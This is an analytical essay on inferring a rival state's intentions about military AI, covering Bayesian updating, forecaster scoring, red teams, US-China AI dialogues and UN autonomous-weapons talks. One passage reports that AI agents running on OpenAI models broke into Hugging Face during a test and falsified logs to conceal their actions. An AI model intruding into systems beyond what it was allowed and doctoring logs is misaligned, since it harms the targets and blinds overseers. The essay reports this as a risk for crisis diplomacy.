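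Mandel and his co-authors got far better results with simple arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent.

A test of fifty people on an artificial problem cannot show that the method never helps, and a written table at least lets a supervisor see how an analyst reached a conclusion. But the method leaves out the likelihood ratio, which matters for judging intentions. Analysts check only whether evidence fits an explanation, not how much more likely that evidence is under one explanation than under another.

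The evidence is better for training forecasters and scoring their forecasts. In a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave some volunteers about an hour of training in probability and common biases. *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, their report on four years of results, found that the trained forecasters were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than the untrained ones. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

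Agencies can score their own work in the same way. Mandel and Barnes (2014) did this for 1,514 forecasts by Canadian strategic analysts and found that the analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones and, if anything, too cautious. But those forecasts were about events that either happen or don't by some date, while "Is B expansionist?" never gets a final answer. The third state would have to break that question into ones that can be settled, such as whether B will call up its reservists before June, and then see whose view of B produced the better forecasts.

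Agencies could also divide the work so that nobody counts a rival's culture twice. One team would study B's history and institutions and estimate how likely B is to be expansionist. Another team, without seeing that estimate, would judge how likely each new piece of evidence would be if B were expansionist and if B were frightened. The second team would still need people who know B well enough to work out how its officers behave when afraid. No experiment seems to have tested this arrangement on judgments about foreign governments, so the case for it rests on Bayes' rule.

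A red team, a group asked by a government to challenge its analysts or argue the rival's case, can help if its members know the rival well. Team B included a great historian of Russia, but the organisers chose its members for their pessimism, so its disagreement with the agencies was not very informative. Asking a colleague to play devil's advocate may not be enough. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people thought of more original arguments when they faced someone who sincerely disagreed with them than when they faced a devil's advocate. For Chinese military AI, a useful red team would include people who read Chinese and disagree with one another about Beijing. Such a team might have warned the Pentagon's editors that "national total war" would mislead readers of the summary.

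### Three observations about B

Suppose the third state still thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is expansionist, and then learns three things about B's AI programme. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each row starts again from 30 percent.

| Observation | Chance if B is expansionist | Chance if B is security-seeking | Likelihood ratio | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
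| B trains a large language model for its headquarters staff | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.32 |
| B trains its targeting software on photographs of the third state's airfields | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.41 |
| B orders software that reads the third state's identity cards and number plates, for several hundred mobile checkpoints | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.72 |

The checkpoint software is the only observation that separates the two kinds of state well, because an army needs it to control a foreign population and has little use for it in defending its own passes. A country that expects an air attack also wants to hit the runways, so the photographs of airfields are less useful evidence, even though they look the most threatening. B might want the checkpoint software to prepare for refugees, so the third state should find out if B has also ordered tents and blankets. If the third state had found no order for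 the software, its estimate would have fallen only from 30 to about 24 percent, because most expansionist states would not place such an order, or would hide it.

Analysts should list the signs of hostile intent before the evidence comes in, because almost any contract looks sinister once someone has found it. They should also check how often each sign appeared in years when nothing happened. That check would have made the KGB's 292 indicators less alarming.

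### What could a state do to be believed?

Few commitments about AI would be costly signals. A government could promise that an officer will approve every target, but an aggressor could make the same promise while giving up very little, and outsiders could not check whether it was kept. Giving up a large share of its advanced chips would be expensive, but a frightened government would find this at least as painful as an ambitious one would, so a refusal would not prove that a government was ambitious.

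Limits on the forces that AI directs are more promising. If B kept its AI-guided guns 60 kilometres from the border, it could still defend its own towns but would have to move the guns before it could support an invasion. The third state could watch for that movement from space without inspecting any software. Armed forces could also publish accident reports, but although this embarrasses them, it is better evidence of their honesty than of their plans.

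Inspectors who wanted to confirm that an officer controls a weapon would need to study its code, its communications and how it behaves under pressure. They could then use what they had learned to jam or deceive it. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this obstacle is general, because an agreement needs enough openness to catch cheating, but that openness may expose a state to attack. Engineers have suggested ways around it, such as sealed logs that a government would open only after an accident, but these remain mostly proposals.

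Many governments therefore aim for more modest confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications and shared rules, which help rivals avoid a war neither wants. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies about incidents at sea. Under the naval agreement, officers from the two sides met every year to review dangerous encounters. A version for AI would let rivals share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. If an uncrewed boat rammed a patrol ship, the two sides would have a forum to discuss whether anyone had ordered it.

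Such a forum would also let an aggressor pass off an attack as a malfunction. Its usefulness would depend on whether the country responsible could produce evidence of a malfunction, and on whether its reported accidents kept happening in places where an attack would have benefited it.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz sees this as a sign that even these two rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war. He lists Britain and France, but not Russia, among the other countries that have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions.

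The agreement is weak evidence of either country's aims. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a "human in the loop" for nuclear decisions, so it gave up nothing by agreeing. A leader planning a war of conquest would also want to decide personally when to use nuclear weapons because, as Horowitz observes, leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis.

The 2024 statement's value lies in preventing accidents, but it leaves a large gap. A human would still take the final decision, but could base it on a warning from software. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Horowitz worries that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine and stop looking for its errors, might lead a future officer to believe such an alarm. He suggests a further agreement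 on human involvement in early warning.

Horowitz also argues that a state takes fewer risks with AI in its nuclear forces when it is confident it could retaliate after an attack. AI that tracks mobile missiles and submarines could reduce that confidence. If he is right, China's willingness to keep machines out of its nuclear decisions may depend more on how it judges American tracking systems and missile defences than on any agreement or statement by the two presidents.

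### From the September channel to the Shenzhen summit

Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, and the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their descriptions, which are almost the same apart from the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Donald Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

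Both texts leave out details that matter more than the difference in names. The Greek site InfoCom points out that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would trigger a message or what the message would contain. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expected a message when an autonomous agent broke into computers in the other country. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, thought the two sides would concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

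The danger is realistic. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. If they had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack. A quick message with technical details could make it easier for them to believe the attack was an accident, especially if the details let Chinese engineers stop it.

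The United States then both encouraged cooperation with China and tightened restrictions on it within ten days. On 10 November, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent abroad. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

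Their accounts of that meeting differ more than the September texts did:

- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
- The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets beside Bessent's account, said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control". It did not mention military operations in that passage.
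- Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement that Bessent described. Even in his version, the words "major" and "involved" are vague. An officer who presses a button every two seconds would count as involved, for example. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in the same article that unless the two sides define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

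Still, Bessent's version goes further than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional war. If the two governments put the promise in writing and named particular operations, each could later accuse the other of breaking it, which would give both some reason to keep it. The leaders also met Vladimir Putin, but they agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks.

### International rules for military AI

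Two wider efforts have also made little progress. The first is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands began in 2023. China endorsed the declaration from the first summit, in The Hague, but not the one from Seoul in 2024, which the United States supported. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, but the United States and China did not. The declarations are not binding, so signing one is an easy way to look responsible. A country that refuses may care less about that than before, or may dislike the organisers' other aims, but its refusal doesn't show what it plans to do with its weapons. The second effort is an American declaration on military AI from 2023, which about sixty countries have endorsed, though China and Russia have not.

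The second effort is at the United Nations, where governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Before the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules but not on whether the rules would be binding. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and that Washington proposed a five-year timetable for voluntary guidelines.

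The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue for another two years (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). InfoCom reports that some formal sessions had been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did, but it would not bind countries that did not join.

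China's position shows how hard it is to infer a motive from a vote. Since 2018 Chinese diplomats have supported banning some autonomous weapons, but they define the banned category very narrowly. In a 2022 paper they applied it to weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they are running and that learn to exceed human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon. A sympathetic reader could see a first step towards a treaty, while a suspicious one could see the same proposal as a way for China to earn credit without restricting its own programmes.

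### Who gains from openness?

Chinese arms-control scholars such as Li Bin have long argued, originally about nuclear weapons, that openness helps the stronger side. When China had few missiles, an attacker who knew their number and location could hope to destroy them all, so uncertainty about either protected them. A similar argument applies to AI. If the US military and the PLA both disclosed which units had working software, the Americans would learn where the PLA was weakest, while the PLA would mostly confirm that it was behind.

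American officials who have tried to negotiate crisis rules with China say their Chinese counterparts also objected that such rules would be like seat belts for a speeding driver. The Chinese officials argued that American ships and aircraft would come more often if encounters near China's coast became safer. On this view, the risk of an accident is useful because it keeps the Americans away. This reasoning would help explain why China's defence minister declined an American call in February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon.

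These arguments are serious when a weak country makes them, but China is now the stronger side in most of its disputes. The Philippines and Brunei could use the same reasoning to justify hiding their own forces, and China's secrecy gives them reason to assume the worst. Secrecy also protects a country that is planning an attack, so other governments can't treat it as proof of weakness.

American sceptics think that China uses talks to gain time. According to Al Bayan, Trump told reporters after the September summit that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead. A country that is behind would gain from a pause. The sceptics can also cite Xi's 2015 statement that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, where it later installed missiles. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan,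 which suggested to the sceptics that Beijing treats talks as a favour it can withdraw.

However, the United States has not paused anything for the present dialogue, and it tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. If China is stalling, it has gained very little so far. Chinese officials could just as easily suspect that Washington is talking about safety to keep them calm while it cuts off their chips. Smaller countries may suspect both governments. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate in Geneva largely on states that used the consensus rule to block progress. Washington's five-year timetable would have taken much longer than the one-year negotiation the organisation wanted.

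### The price of each mistake

A government that reassures an expansionist rival may lose a military advantage it cannot recover. After the Munich agreement of 1938, Czechoslovakia gave up the border fortifications that might have slowed a German invasion, and Germany occupied the rest of the country within six months. The United States might similarly sell China chips that improve the PLA's targeting, or delay arms for Taiwan, and find out too late that Beijing had been preparing to attack.

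Hostility towards a rival that seeks security does harm more slowly, as the security dilemma sets in and the rival's moderates lose arguments at home. According to Horowitz, China might also automate more of its nuclear warning system if it came to doubt its ability to retaliate. The United States would then face a greater risk of accidental war with a country that had not wanted to fight.

A simple inequality shows how the two costs affect the choice. Let p be the probability that the rival is expansionist, E the loss from reassuring it if it is, and S the loss from hostility if it is not. Reassurance has the lower expected loss when

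pE < (1 − p)S

If p is 0.30, reassurance is the better choice as long as E is less than about 2.3 times S. Two ministers who accept the same intelligence estimate may still disagree about policy, because one is more worried about appeasing an aggressor, as at Munich, and the other about an accidental nuclear war. Their debate would be more useful if they stated these fears instead of accusing each other of misunderstanding China.

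States can usually choose something between complete trust and open hostility, and some measures, such as an incident channel, do little harm even if the rival turns out to be expansionist. China could lie through the channel or leave a message unanswered, but the United States would keep all its weapons and could still check what China told it. Chip sales are harder to reverse because the PLA would keep the chips. The third state can likewise give B a telephone number this week for reporting stray drones, but wait to move its guns back from the border until B has moved its own.
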